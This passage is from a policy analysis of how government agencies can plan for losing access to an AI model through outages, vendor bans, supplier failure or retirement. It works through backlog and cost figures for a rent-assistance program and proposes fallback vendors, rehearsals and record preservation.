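Temporary outages need different preparations from a model's withdrawal. On June 10, 2025, a routine update to OpenAI's servers disconnected many of them from the network, and ChatGPT and OpenAI's API produced errors for more than ten hours. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, made ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users at the same time. It also disrupted public bodies' websites, including that of New Jersey's transit agency. Agencies rarely publish records of such outages, so it's hard to know how much government work they have stopped.

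The Cloudflare outage also shows that two vendors can fail together. Anthropic has supplied Claude to agencies through Google's cloud as well as Amazon's, so an agency that chose Gemini as a fallback for Claude might be running both models on Google's cloud. It should ask which companies each service relies on before treating one as the other's backup.

A supplier can also go out of business. In March 2024, the Los Angeles school district launched Ed, a chatbot for students and parents. The company that built it, AllHere, furloughed most of its staff about three months later, and the district switched Ed off after paying roughly $3 million. A contract with a second model developer would not have helped much, because the district had lost the people who ran the application.

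Retirement usually comes with more warning. Anthropic, for example, gave 61 days' notice before withdrawing the dated Sonnet version. The table shows which fallbacks would work for each kind of loss.

| Fallback | Outage at the cloud host | Ban on the vendor | Integrator goes out of business | Version retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model on another cloud | Yes | No | No | Only if that cloud keeps it longer |
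| Newer model from the same vendor | Only on another cloud | No | No | Yes |
| Another vendor's model | Only on another cloud | Yes | Only if someone else can run the application | Yes |
| Staff working without AI | Yes, if they can open the documents | Yes | Yes, if they can open the documents | Yes |

Only the option in the last row works against every kind of loss, and it's also the slowest. An agency that cut staff because AI saved time may not have enough people left to use it.

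### A continuity plan for the rent program

An agency should first rank its functions by how much harm an interruption would do after an hour, a day and a month. Federal guidance on contingency planning already calls for agencies to set a maximum tolerable downtime for their systems. The limit might be an hour for sorting security alerts and months for drafting emails, which staff could do themselves.

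For the rent program, the limit depends on how quickly unprocessed claims pile up. Suppose the program receives 400 claims each working day and has 30 caseworkers, who each decide 15 claims a day with the model's summaries and 10 without them. Together they can decide 450 claims a day with the model and 300 without it. The backlog grows by 100 claims a day while the model is unavailable and shrinks by only 50 a day after it returns, so clearing the backlog takes twice as long as the interruption lasted.

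Claude was unavailable through GSA's services for about 25 working days. An interruption that long would leave the program with 2,500 unprocessed claims, which would take another 50 working days to clear.

Some claimants can't wait. If 40 of the day's claims come from people about to lose their homes, four caseworkers can decide them without the model. The plan should name those caseworkers and explain how they will identify urgent claims, because the system that normally sorts claims may be down too.

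For the rest, the agency needs another vendor's model that has already passed the same tests, including those on payslips with back pay. This backup model needs its own prompt and security authorization. The official responsible for the program should approve it in advance and name who can order the switch, so that nobody has to decide during an emergency.

The fallback doesn't have to do every task equally well. Suppose it reads ordinary payslips well but fails on back pay, which appears in 20 claims a day. Caseworkers could read the documents in those claims themselves. At 15 extra minutes per claim, this would take five hours a day, or ten minutes for each of the 30 caseworkers. The agency would still avoid most of the delay without accepting known errors.

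The agency should secure its records before it cancels anything. HHS told staff it would preserve their user history when it disabled Claude, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. Because GSA's clause generally requires contractors to delete government data when a contract ends, the plan should include a ready-to-send letter listing the records the contractor must keep. A ban on all use could stop auditors from rerunning old cases on the withdrawn model, so the agency should ask for an exception for audits and appeals.

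Twice a year, the program could run on the fallback for a day, with a few caseworkers using no AI. The agency would find out how long the switch takes, whether passwords, document formats and staff instructions still work, and whether 10 claims a day without AI is realistic. That pace may be too fast for caseworkers hired since the model arrived, who may never have had to find the right income figure in a pile of documents.

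### The cost of a second vendor

The newer OneGov agreements have no minimum purchase, so an agency would pay for few tokens until it needed the fallback. Most of the cost would be staff time for tests and rehearsals. A program that already uses a second model to check the first one's answers has done some of this work.

Suppose the fallback costs $30,000 a year to maintain and takes one working day to start. Without it, the agency could prevent a backlog by paying caseworkers overtime. The 100 extra claims would take 75 hours a day, which costs $4,500 at $60 an hour. The table shows how likely an interruption must be in a given year for the fallback to save more than it costs, assuming caseworkers work as fast with it as with the original model.

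| Interruption, in working days | Unprocessed claims at the end, without overtime | Working days to clear them | Overtime to prevent the backlog | Yearly chance needed to justify the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | $4,500 | Never |
| 25 | 2,500 | 50 | $112,500 | 28% |
| 125 | 12,500 | 250 | $562,500 | 5% |

For a one-day outage, the agency would do better to wait or pay overtime. A 25-day interruption like the one in 2026 would have to happen more than once every four years to justify the fallback on cost alone. The case for the fallback is much stronger if a withdrawal lasts six months.

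But these figures assume that caseworkers could work an extra two and a half hours every day, which is unlikely for long. If they can't, claimants would wait a combined total of about 94,000 days, found by adding up the backlog over the 75 working days of interruption and recovery. A fallback would prevent nearly all of this delay. Even if the chance of such an interruption were only 10 percent a year, the fallback would cost the agency about $3.20 for each expected day of delay it prevented. That seems good value when a late payment can lead to an eviction, but it would be hard to justify for a tool that drafts emails.

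Agencies also need to compare their plans. After the Claude order, the Treasury, State, HHS and the FDA all relied on OpenAI, Google or both. If most agencies choose the same fallback, they could all move to it on the same day and exceed the vendor's capacity. A later dispute with that vendor would also interrupt even more of the government's work. GSA could collect the plans each year, ask vendors how much extra demand they could handle, and encourage some agencies to choose a different fallback.
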